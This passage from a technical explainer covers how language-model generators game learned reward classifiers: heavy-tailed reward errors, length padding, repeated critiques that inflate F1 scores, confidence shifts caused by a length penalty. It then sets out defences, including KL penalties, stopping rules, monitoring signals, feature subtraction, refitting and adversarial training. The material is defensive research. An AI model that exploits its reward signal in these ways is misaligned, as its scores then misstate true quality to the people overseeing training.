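With the light tail, each of these routes requires about 10 nats of divergence, and any way of gaining 10 points requires at least about 7.6. With the heavy tail, almost no divergence is needed. The average score rises sharply and the penalty stays small, but true quality hardly changes because 99.99% of the outputs are the same as before.

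The reassuring half of the theory needs more conditions. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is essential, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. Outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have normally distributed errors, and all other outputs have none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but strong selection still picks outputs near the average whose errors inflate their scores. The selected outputs' quality therefore never exceeds one standard deviation above average.

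They then tested two real reward models, scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with one based on Pythia 1.4B, and both random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model with Starling 7B. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas in the catastrophic case a few nats would raise it a lot.

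This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only two reward models and a stronger search could find larger scores. It also doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which light-tailed, independent errors would not produce. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in practice depend on quality, so that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the output worse. If so, the penalty offers no guarantee even with light tails.

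Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created the heavy-tailed case. They raised a classifier's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergence in place of KL divergence, which penalises making any output vastly more likely than before much more heavily, it rose and mostly levelled off. This may be partly because the Rényi penalty was stronger overall, since they gave both penalties the same weight and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence at the orders they tested.

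Those transformations preserve the ranking, so they would not change best-of-n at all. An engineer who trains against a classifier should plot its scores and consider capping or compressing the extremes, which loses little if they carry no real information. Kwa and colleagues warn against doing this where true quality is heavy-tailed. For example, capping a trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

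Best-of-n can still fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues prove that it limits how fast the score can grow, but Kwa and colleagues also show that true quality may not improve with the score. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, outputs selected for ever higher scores end up, on average, no better than unselected ones.

### A rule for stopping in time

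Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that guarantees true quality won't fall. They worked with small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They describe a generator's behaviour by its occupancy measure, which lists how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, and the angle θ between the classifier's weights and the true reward's weights measures how much the two rewards disagree.

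Suppose training moves the behaviour in a direction at angle φ to the classifier's reward, and the true reward is at most θ away from the classifier's. The angle between the movement and the true reward is then at most φ + θ, so true reward must be rising as long as that sum is below 90 degrees. The engineer can't observe the true reward, but can measure how much the classifier's score rises per unit of movement, which is proportional to the cosine of φ. The rule is to stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain falls below half its maximum.

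In the experiments, which varied the worlds, rewards and optimisation pressure, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall.

The rule needs an upper bound on θ, and its guarantee no longer holds if that bound is too low. The rule also needs the occupancy measure, which is easy to compute for a small grid but extremely hard for a language model. An engineer could estimate θ from expert judgements of true quality, but could also use those judgements to track true quality directly. For language models, the rule is more useful as a reason to be suspicious when each further movement raises the score by less.

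### What to watch during a run

The most important signal is a quality measure not used in training, taken at fixed intervals on the same held-out prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran their stronger evaluator every 10 steps on 128 prompts. When gaming starts to do damage, the quality measure flattens and then falls while the classifier score keeps rising.

Optimisation should stop when the independent measure of quality starts to fall. A widening gap between that measure and the classifier's score is not enough reason to stop, because selecting on an imperfect score opens a gap from the beginning, even while true quality is improving. Gao and colleagues nonetheless treat the gap as a sign of how far the generator exploits the classifier.

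Noise can hide that turn or produce a false one. If each of 128 prompts yields a win or a loss against the starting generator, the win rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts it is about 3. Picking the best checkpoint also brings back the winner's curse. If 47 checkpoints, the usual number in Raychev and colleagues' runs, were all equally good and each was scored with the independent error expected from 128 prompts, the top scorer would look about 10 points better than it was. A low reading needs a second measurement before anyone ends the run, and the chosen checkpoint needs a final score on fresh prompts.

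The independent measure may also share the classifier's faults. In one of Raychev and colleagues' best-rated runs, 94% of the generator's stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect that nearly all of them opened alike. When a different judge compared outputs from the two kinds of training in two settings, it chose the kind the gold judge favoured in only 42 of 80 cases, no better than chance. That was still a weak check, because the second judge came from the same family of models. A small set of human judgements at a few checkpoints is more useful than frequent scores from a model closely related to the classifier.

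Feature drift, the change in a feature's average between the starting generator and the current one, takes much less work to track. A program can compute it for length, citations, formatting and repeated lines at every checkpoint. Gaming usually appears as one or two features moving steadily in the direction the classifier rewards. The classifier's training data gives a scale for judging the drift. If good answers in that data were on average 40 words longer than bad ones, and the generator's answers have grown by 300 words, the classifier is rewarding extra length that the data doesn't justify.

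Drift in a listed feature can be a false alarm, because better answers to hard questions may be longer. Tracking drift can also miss gaming through a feature that nobody listed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so a steady average length is weak evidence that the generator isn't gaming the classifier. Averages also hide the heavy-tailed case, in which one output in ten thousand accounts for all of the gain. Logging the highest scores at each checkpoint, and how much the top 1% contribute to the average, would reveal this case immediately, but KL divergence would not.

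The third signal comes from reading the 20 or 30 highest-scoring outputs at each major checkpoint together, so that repetition stands out. When gaming begins, these outputs start to share the same opening, reassuring phrases and structure, whatever the question. Reading catches tricks that no listed feature covers, but the polish that raises the classifier's score can also mislead a reader, particularly on unfamiliar subjects. Fully checking a few of the outputs' factual claims or calculations is a better use of time than skimming many more outputs.

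If the independent measure falls and a repeat measurement confirms it, the engineer should stop and go back to the checkpoint where the measure was highest. If the only warning comes from drift or from reading outputs, it makes sense to pause the run, have people compare current outputs with earlier ones, and apply the rephrasing test from the previous section to the suspicious ones. Restarting with the same classifier and a larger KL penalty is unlikely to achieve more than stopping earlier would have. Optimising further safely requires a better classifier, and the outputs that exposed the fault show what it has to get right.

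## Removing or penalising the features that are gamed

When a test or training run shows that a generator is gaming a feature, the obvious fix is to stop rewarding that feature. An engineer can drop it from the classifier and refit the other weights, subtract its estimated contribution from the score, or penalise it. Each fix removes one way to raise the score, but the optimisation continues and the generator shifts to whichever remaining way is easiest.

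In the earlier example with ten units of effort and a score of 0.8*a* + *p*, the generator put everything into polish, for a quality of 3.16. If the engineer drops polish from the score, the generator stops gaming it but puts all ten units into accuracy instead, so the quality is still 3.16. Halving the credit for polish has the same result.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced a similar effect in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, for 600 steps against the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, with a penalty on length:

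score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, changing only the random seed. The averages at the two ends were:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (general knowledge, answered in free text) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

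Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. An engineer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success.

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues think it had this effect because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident wording, so cutting hedges shortens an answer without lowering its reward.

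This is good evidence that a penalty can work as intended on its target and still do harm, but weaker evidence about how the harm came about. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and the shorter answers may have left out useful content. The reward model also may not have favoured long answers much to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues note that some recent reward models have a reversed length bias, which they attribute to developers, including Skywork-V2's, balancing the training data for length.

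### Subtracting a feature's contribution

In that experiment the researchers chose the size of the penalty by hand. Subtraction estimates it from data instead. The engineer takes a fixed test set and finds the weighted sum of features that best approximates the classifier's score on it. If *g*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i* in that sum, the repaired score is

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *g*ᵢφᵢ(*x*)

On the test set, the repaired score has a weight of exactly zero on feature *i*, and the weights on the other features stay the same.

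Dropping a gamed feature and refitting the classifier changes the other weights. Suppose length and citations, both measured in standard deviations, have weights of 0.5 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5. In a least-squares refit without length, the weight on citations rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85, because citations now partly stand in for length. A generator that was padding its answers can then raise its score more by adding citations, including citations to sources it hasn't read.

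Subtraction avoids that problem, but it can still change how the generator uses the other features. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case in which the features are normally distributed among the starting generator's outputs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then moves each feature's average by its covariance with the score, divided by β. To put numbers on this, suppose the score is length + confidence + accuracy, each in standard deviations, that true quality is accuracy alone, and that β is 1. Among the starting generator's outputs, longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and slightly more accurate (0.3), while confidence and accuracy are unrelated. Optimisation moves the averages by these amounts:

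| Score | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Length subtracted | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The classifier gives confidence the same weight in both rows. In the second row, confidence rises more because the reward for length had been limiting it, and accuracy rises less because that reward had been raising it.

### Five outcomes with the same test results

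Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by its effect on true quality and on the other spurious features. A feature is spurious if it doesn't help predict true quality once the remaining features are known.

- Success: true quality rises and no other spurious feature moves.
- Success with side effects: true quality rises, but another spurious feature moves too.
- Substitution: another spurious feature moves, and true quality stays the same or falls.
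- Overcorrection: no other spurious feature moves, but true quality falls.
- No effect: nothing moves.

In the example above, subtracting length can lead to any of the five, depending on how length correlates with confidence and accuracy in the starting generator's outputs:

| Correlation with confidence | Correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
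| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The classifier, the repair and the test set are the same in every row, so every metric computed from the test set is also the same, including ranking accuracy, the correlation between score and length, and even the correlation between score and true quality.

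The classification does not distinguish increases in a feature from decreases. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, subtracting length would lower confidence by 0.5, and this would still count as a side effect or a substitution. A report on a repair should therefore include the direction in which each feature moved.

Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no measure computed on a fixed test set can always separate the first four outcomes, even one that uses the true quality of every test output. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised problem, and that the test set stays the same while the starting generator changes. It shows that misleading cases exist at any strength of KL penalty, but not how common they are.

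It also allows an exception when the test outputs come from the starting generator itself. The correlations in the table are then visible, and one could in principle predict the result of training by weighting each output by e^(score/β). Best-of-n on the generator's own outputs is a practical approximation to this.

A second theorem shows what extra measurement is enough. The engineer optimises one generator against the original score and another against the repaired score, then compares their outputs. The changes in average true quality and in each spurious feature identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the assumptions are the important part:

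- The engineer can measure true quality and has listed all the spurious features.
- No feature duplicates a combination of the others.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this fails for some counts, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.
- Scores and features stay within finite limits on the starting generator's outputs.

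In practice the list of features is never complete, so a clean result rules out substitution only among the listed features. Because the method compares averages, it would also miss a feature that became more extreme in both directions. Sampling noise always produces some change, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend counting a change only if it exceeds a stated margin of error.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Subtracting a feature can widen the spread of scores if that feature was offsetting others. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the typical size of the scores grows by 26%, which makes the KL penalty correspondingly weaker. An engineer should compare the spread before and after a repair and adjust β to match.

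### Published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published methods for removing length bias, using best-of-n with five reward models. One method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

That figure pools answers to different prompts, but a generator gains only by choosing among answers to the same prompt. After the repair, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers within prompts, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On school arithmetic, all five favoured longer answers, and the four newer ones did so more than before. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on arithmetic fell by 3.6 points. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose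 in two others.

Pooling data across prompts can mislead. Suppose a classifier's scores don't depend on length, but it gives higher scores to all answers to essay questions, which happen to be long. The pooled data will show a length bias, and subtracting it will make shorter answers score higher on every question. Measuring each score and feature relative to its prompt's average before estimating the feature's contribution avoids this problem.

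Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the retests. Another 12 reported that true quality improved after optimisation but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure whether true quality changed after optimisation. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised generator's outputs, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. These gaps in the evidence do not show that the repairs failed, and one of the two retested methods still improved true quality with four of the five reward models.

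Lamparth and colleagues recommend that new work test a repair on at least two starting generators from different model families, using best-of-n or a short training run, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Correlations can suggest other features to track, but they don't reliably predict how a penalty will change those features. Across 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore be expected to encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change measurably in the training experiment.

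### One repair after another

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained a model to compare two responses, write critiques of them and name the better one. Existing models of this kind often picked the right response for bad reasons, so the researchers added a reward for critiques that resembled those written by people.

The first reward was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

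They then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. If the human made two points and the model makes 20, including both, recall is 1 but precision is 0.1 and F1 is only 0.18. In long runs, the model learned to raise its reward another way, by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and it identified the better response less often.

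Repeating a correct point could increase the model's reward. The model received the extra reward when F1 exceeded 0.5. If it makes one of the human's two points and one wrong point, F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no extra reward. If it makes the correct point ten times and the wrong one once, and the scorer counts every repeat, precision rises to 10/11 and F1 to 0.65, so it gets the full amount. A learned model supplied the reward where no human critiques existed, and repetition may have inflated that reward too.

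The next fix was to instruct the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. A generator could perhaps get round this by rewording the same point each time.

On a small, fixed test, recall had agreed with 46 of 49 hand-labelled judgements, more than any other measure Wang and colleagues tried, though the runner-up agreed with 45. Nothing in the test suggested that recall would be so easy to game, and none of the critiques in it came from a model trained to maximise recall.

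### Padding a list of emotions

A penalty can also prevent gaming with few apparent drawbacks. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions of the person in a video clip. The reward compared the list with human labels after merging synonyms. The model produced long lists of redundant words, because adding a synonym of a word already on the list did not lower the reward and any extra word might match a label.

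The researchers tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words than the human labels contain. The table gives the factors for a clip with three labels and the benchmark score after training with each penalty.

| Penalty factor | 6 words listed | 12 words listed | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
| log(labels) / log(words) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
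| labels / words | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (extra words + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 |

All three stopped the overlong lists. The harshest made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. These averaged 68.05 and 68.00 over three runs, so the choice between them hardly matters on this benchmark. Oddly, the logarithmic version gives zero reward for any extra word when a clip has only one label.

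The benchmark uses the same measure that the model had gamed. Some of the unpenalised model's score of 68.39 may have come from padding, so the small drop doesn't show that the penalties made the lists worse. The penalised model kept most of reinforcement learning's gain over a model trained on the same data by imitation, which scored 62.84. A better test of the penalties would be to ask people which list describes the clip better.

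The penalties probably do so little harm partly because they start only above the number of words a person used, so a list of ordinary length isn't penalised. By contrast, the length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment applied to every token, including those that a good answer needed.

### When the gamed feature carries real information

Length is hard to correct for because longer answers often are better, up to a point, so subtracting all of its contribution removes useful signal along with the bias. When a correction lowers true quality, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting a quarter, half and three quarters of the feature's contribution, optimising against each version, and measuring the true quality of the results. If any version produces higher true quality than the original score did, the full subtraction was too large. If they all produce lower quality, the feature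 probably carries information that the classifier needs.

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, analyse a similar problem in AI search. Website owners rewrite their pages so that a search engine's language model will cite them, and the engine can penalise signs of manipulation. If good pages also tend to show those signs, the penalty demotes good pages too. With ρ for the correlation between quality and manipulation, the best penalty in their model has the form

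α\* = max(0, (*B* − *C*ρ) / *K*)

*B* is how much a small penalty reduces citations of the rewritten pages. *C* is the harm from demoting good pages, which grows with the weight the engine puts on avoiding such mistakes and with how much pages vary in quality and manipulation. *K* reflects diminishing returns and the drawbacks of a harsh defence. If *B* is 0.3, *C* is 0.5 and *K* is 1, the best penalty is 0.3 when quality and manipulation are uncorrelated, 0.15 when their correlation is 0.3, and zero when it is 0.6 or higher.

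The formula is an approximation for small penalties and holds everything except the correlation fixed. The model also takes the harm from mistakes to be proportional to the correlation, which partly assumes the conclusion but is reasonable. The same reasoning applies to a quality classifier. The more closely a gamed feature correlates with quality, the weaker the penalty on it should be, and the less a penalty can achieve.

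Xu and colleagues measure the useful part of a rewrite separately. Their system subtracts credit from a page's suspicion score, up to a cap, for each factual claim that the rewrite makes more prominent and the original page supports. A rewritten page about earphones gets credit for emphasising the battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but not for adding "industry-leading". In their data, the number of supported claims was almost unrelated to manipulation (correlations between −0.05 and 0.1), so the credit and the penalty did not work against each other. On three benchmarks, the system had the best combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

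A language model counts the supported claims, so the count is another learned score that a generator could game, though the cap limits how much the generator could gain. Davidson and colleagues likewise repaired their game classifier mostly by adding features.

### Choosing between dropping, capping and penalising

The earlier classifier that added 0.5 points per 100 words had training answers of 100 to 400 words. These are the points that length adds under each repair, compared with a 100-word answer:

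| Repair | 400 words | 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| Drop length | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 400 words | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cap, then subtract 0.5 per further 100 words | 1.5 | −21.5 |

Dropping a feature is the right choice when it doesn't help predict quality once the other features are known, as with the triple spaces that raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores. A large neural classifier has no separate feature to drop, but the engineer can remove the pattern from the text before scoring, for instance by collapsing repeated spaces.

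A cap suits a feature that is informative within the range of the training data and harmless beyond it. The classifier still uses the feature up to the cap but stops rewarding increases past it. A generator can still pad a short answer to 400 words, but this raises the score by at most 1.5 points, well below the 4-point gap between the average good and bad answers.

A penalty makes sense only when the excess itself makes the output worse, as 4,600 words of padding do for a reader. It should start above the level that good outputs need and be just strong enough to stop the feature drifting. If the generator games an informative feature within its ordinary range, none of the three will separate the useful part from the rest, and the classifier needs a new feature that measures the useful part directly.

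## Refitting the classifier on the generator's own outputs

In refitting, the engineer retrains the classifier during optimisation on the generator's current outputs. The outputs that have been raising the score become training examples, so the classifier can learn to stop giving them high scores. Unlike every repair in the last section, refitting doesn't depend on someone noticing which feature the generator is gaming.

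### The loop

1. Sample outputs from the current generator.
2. Label them for quality, or treat them all as bad examples and set them against good ones, such as expert demonstrations.
3. Refit the classifier on the new examples, usually mixed with older ones.
4. Optimise the generator against the refitted classifier, for anything from one training step to several thousand.
5. Start again from step 1.

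Suppose the only feature is length. Expert answers average 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, and the generator's answers have the same spread around their own average. If both are normally distributed, the best classifier for telling them apart has these weights:

| Generator's average length | Weight per 100 words | Log-odds that a 1,500-word answer is an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 400 words | +1 | +10.5 |
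| 500 words | 0 | 0 |
| 600 words | −1 | −9.5 |

A classifier frozen at the first row assigns a probability near 1 that an expert wrote a 1,500-word answer, although no expert wrote anything that long. Once the generator's answers average 600 words, refitting reverses the sign of the weight on length, and the same answer scores very low.

This example also shows the method's two main weaknesses. When the two averages are equal, the weight is zero and the classifier gives the generator no direction. If each round of optimisation moves the generator's average by 200 words, that average swings between 400 and 600 without settling. Keeping older samples in the training data damps the swings, because the classifier is then fitted to outputs from several rounds.

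Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, run this loop with a classifier that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Adversarial imitation learning does the same with an expert's actions and a learner's. An ideal classifier outputs *p*/(*p* + *q*) for each example, where *p* is how often the expert produces it and *q* is how often the generator does. The loop ends when *p* and *q* are equal for every example, which makes the output one half everywhere.

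If the outputs aren't labeled in step 2, they all count as bad examples, even the good ones. The generator can then learn to resemble the demonstrations but isn't rewarded for surpassing them. Labels remove this limit, but someone has to supply them in every round.

### A frozen and a refitted classifier compared

The cleanest comparison comes from Wiliński and colleagues, who call their method PARED. Their experts were 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The generator was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that they had first trained to imitate those responses. The classifier used the eight features described earlier: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, each divided by 10, the proportions of five topics, and length in tokens, divided by 2,048. It then added the square of each feature and the product of each pair, making 44 terms, and estimated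 the probability that the response was an expert's:

*D* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w**·*P*(φ) + *b*)))

Here *P*(φ) is the list of 44 terms, **w** their weights and *b* a constant. The generator's reward was log *D*, with a KL penalty. Each audience had its own classifier.

In one run, Wiliński and colleagues froze the classifier's weights after the first fit. In the other, they refitted the weights with every new batch of responses after a short warm-up. Each refit gave equal weight to the original data and to the generator's responses from the last 30 steps, paired with matching demonstrations.

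The frozen weights on length were positive, at 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, and so were the weights on its square, at 2.75 and 0.88. By these two terms alone, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that a response is an expert's by about 10 for adults and 8 for children. Length also interacts with the other features, which changes the exact effect. The generator took this route:

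| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Area under the curve near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original chat model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The experts' responses averaged 532 tokens, so nothing in the data justified 1,480.

An area under the curve of 0.5 would mean that the classifier can't distinguish the experts' responses from the generator's. At 0.076, the classifier scores the generator's response above the expert's in about 92% of pairs. The win rates rule out the possibility that the generator had become better than the experts. Imitation alone had reached a win rate of 79.0%, and training against the frozen classifier undid much of what the generator had learned. When the judge compared the two trained generators directly, the refitted run won 84.2%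 of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

An engineer can track this number without new quality labels during any run that uses demonstrations. A value well below 0.5 is a good reason to stop and check the outputs.

The failure was much milder when training started from the original chat model without imitation. Length did not grow uncontrollably under the frozen classifier, and a direct comparison between the frozen and refitted runs showed no clear winner.

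### Dropping length instead

Wiliński and colleagues also repeated the experiment with length removed from the feature map. These are win rates against the original chat model:

| Features | Starting point | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | After imitation | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All eight | Original chat model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length | After imitation | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Original chat model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

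When the classifier had no length feature, refitting made almost no difference. Nearly all of the benefit of refitting after imitation therefore came from closing the length loophole, which an engineer who knew about it could have closed by deleting the feature. In runs that started from the original chat model, deleting length appears to have worked much better than refitting with it. The runs with and without length were evaluated separately, so small differences between them mean little, but a gap of 12 points is hard to dismiss.

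Refitting has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know which features the generator is gaming. Length was easy to find here because it is the first feature anyone would suspect and it had a named weight, but many gamed features are neither obvious nor listed. Refitting also kept length in the classifier, along with any real information it carried, and held the average output length within about 120 tokens of the experts'. When the list of features is short, it makes sense to inspect the weights first, remove the features that are plainly exploitable, and then refit to catch what the inspection missed.

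Refitting the weights, however often, can't help a classifier detect a fault that its features don't record. Wiliński and colleagues show that their classifier can learn nothing more once the generator's averages on the classifier's 44 terms match the experts' averages.

The win rates are also limited because a language model wrote the demonstrations and a single language model judged the results. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Separately, a classifier distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from a weaker model's responses with an area under the curve of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets and only the instructions differed, the figure fell to 0.676. Much of what such a classifier learns may therefore be which model wrote the text.

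It is also unclear why refitting raised the win rate above what imitation had achieved. The refitted classifier was barely better than guessing from the start, at 0.52, and the generator's features moved slightly further from the experts' during training. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's bias towards certain styles or lengths may explain part of the gain. With a different generator, Gemma 3-4B, training against the refitted classifier after imitation gave a win rate of 61.8%, while maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings gave 75.9%.

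### Fresh labels in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the version of the loop that uses labels. In each of four rounds, they had a small generator write pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and used a much larger reward model, in place of human judges, to choose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new classifier on those choices and optimised the generator against it for 6,000 steps.

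When the generator was optimised against the first classifier, true quality, measured by the larger model, collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer happened. One variant kept the amount of data constant by training each classifier only on the latest round's labels, and it still did far better than the first round. The improvement must therefore have come from labelling the outputs of an optimised generator. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it also used four times as much data.

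Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little gaming remained after four. It was safest to restart each round from the original generator and keep only the improved classifier. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest generator, it gamed the second classifier as well, and its average quality stayed at or below zero on the larger model's scale for the remaining rounds. They attribute this to lost variety, since a generator that has stopped producing alternatives gives the next classifier nothing better to reward. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

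These were tiny models under very heavy optimisation, so the number of rounds is a weaker guide than the advice to restart. The labels were also as reliable in the fourth round as in the first, whereas human judges may become less reliable as the generator is trained further to produce outputs that look good. Refitting corrects the classifier where it disagrees with its labels, but it also trains the classifier to reproduce any mistakes in those labels.

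### When the loop becomes unstable

Accurate labels don't guarantee that the loop will settle. In *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023) wanted to generate images of letters that resist attack. Their attack alters an image in small steps until a recognition program misreads it, and the number of steps measures the letter's true quality. They trained a neural network to predict that number. A generator trained to raise the prediction produced letters with noisy dots around the edges of the image, which had high predicted scores but much lower real ones.

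The obvious remedy was to keep retraining the predictor on the new images and their real scores. A program could measure those scores exactly, so this was close to the ideal case for refitting. But in a preliminary trial, Kataoka and colleagues found the strategy "unstable" and abandoned it. They give no further details, so we know that the problem occurs but not how often or why. They eventually dropped the predictor and trained the generator to make letters that the frozen recognition program identified easily. The average number of steps needed to cause a misreading rose from 17.8 to 21.7, although the most resistant letters came to look alike.

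*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers the general explanation that each refit changes the generator's target, so progress against one classifier may not help against the next.

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points to a more specific cause, which is that the features are fixed. It trained image generators to reduce the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of features in real and generated images. When a frozen network supplied the features, the distance fell by 29.4% over one stretch of training, while the same distance measured with a network not used in training rose by 8.5%. *AdvFD* also added a second network and kept retraining it to find differences between real and generated images. This addressed a limit of PARED, whose features could not change.

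At first this made matters far worse. Doubling every feature quadruples the Fréchet distance, so the second network could increase the distance just by producing larger numbers, without finding any new difference. The fix, called whitening, rescales the features so that real images always have the same spread in every direction. These are the results for one of the smaller generators, where lower is better:

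| Training | Standard image distance | Distance under three networks not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features only | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| Refitted features, no whitening | 10.69 | 40.54 |
| Refitted features, whitened | 0.79 | 6.03 |

Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability in their runs. Their classifier had only 44 weights, with a penalty on large ones, which limited how unstable it could become. They also describe a concurrent project, VARL, in which classifiers given whole stories exploited length and destabilised training, while classifiers given summarised features were more stable. A small feature map therefore seems to make refitting safer, though it also limits what refitting can correct.

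### Attacking the classifier before the run

Another way to avoid a moving target is to find the classifier's faults first, retrain it on them, and then freeze it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is an early large attempt at this with language models. A fixed generator continued short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote passages with injuries that it missed, a language model paraphrased those passages, and contractors later used a tool that suggested which words to change. These attacks added about 19,000 training examples.

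Without a filter, 2.4% of the continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' study contained an injury. The first classifier, set to reject about a third of all continuations, reduced this to roughly 0.003%. After adversarial training the figure was 0.002%, but each estimate rests on too few failures to tell the two apart. Ordinary samples from the generator could not have revealed the improvement, which appeared only under attack, when contractors produced failures at half the previous rate. Ziegler and colleagues never trained the generator against the classifier, so their result concerns resistance to people with a search tool. Even at half the previous rate, many failures remain for a stronger search to find.

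*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaced the contractors with a second generator, trained to write responses that the target classifier scored above average and another classifier scored very low. People judged these responses worse than ordinary ones in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on which of three leading reward models was the target. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

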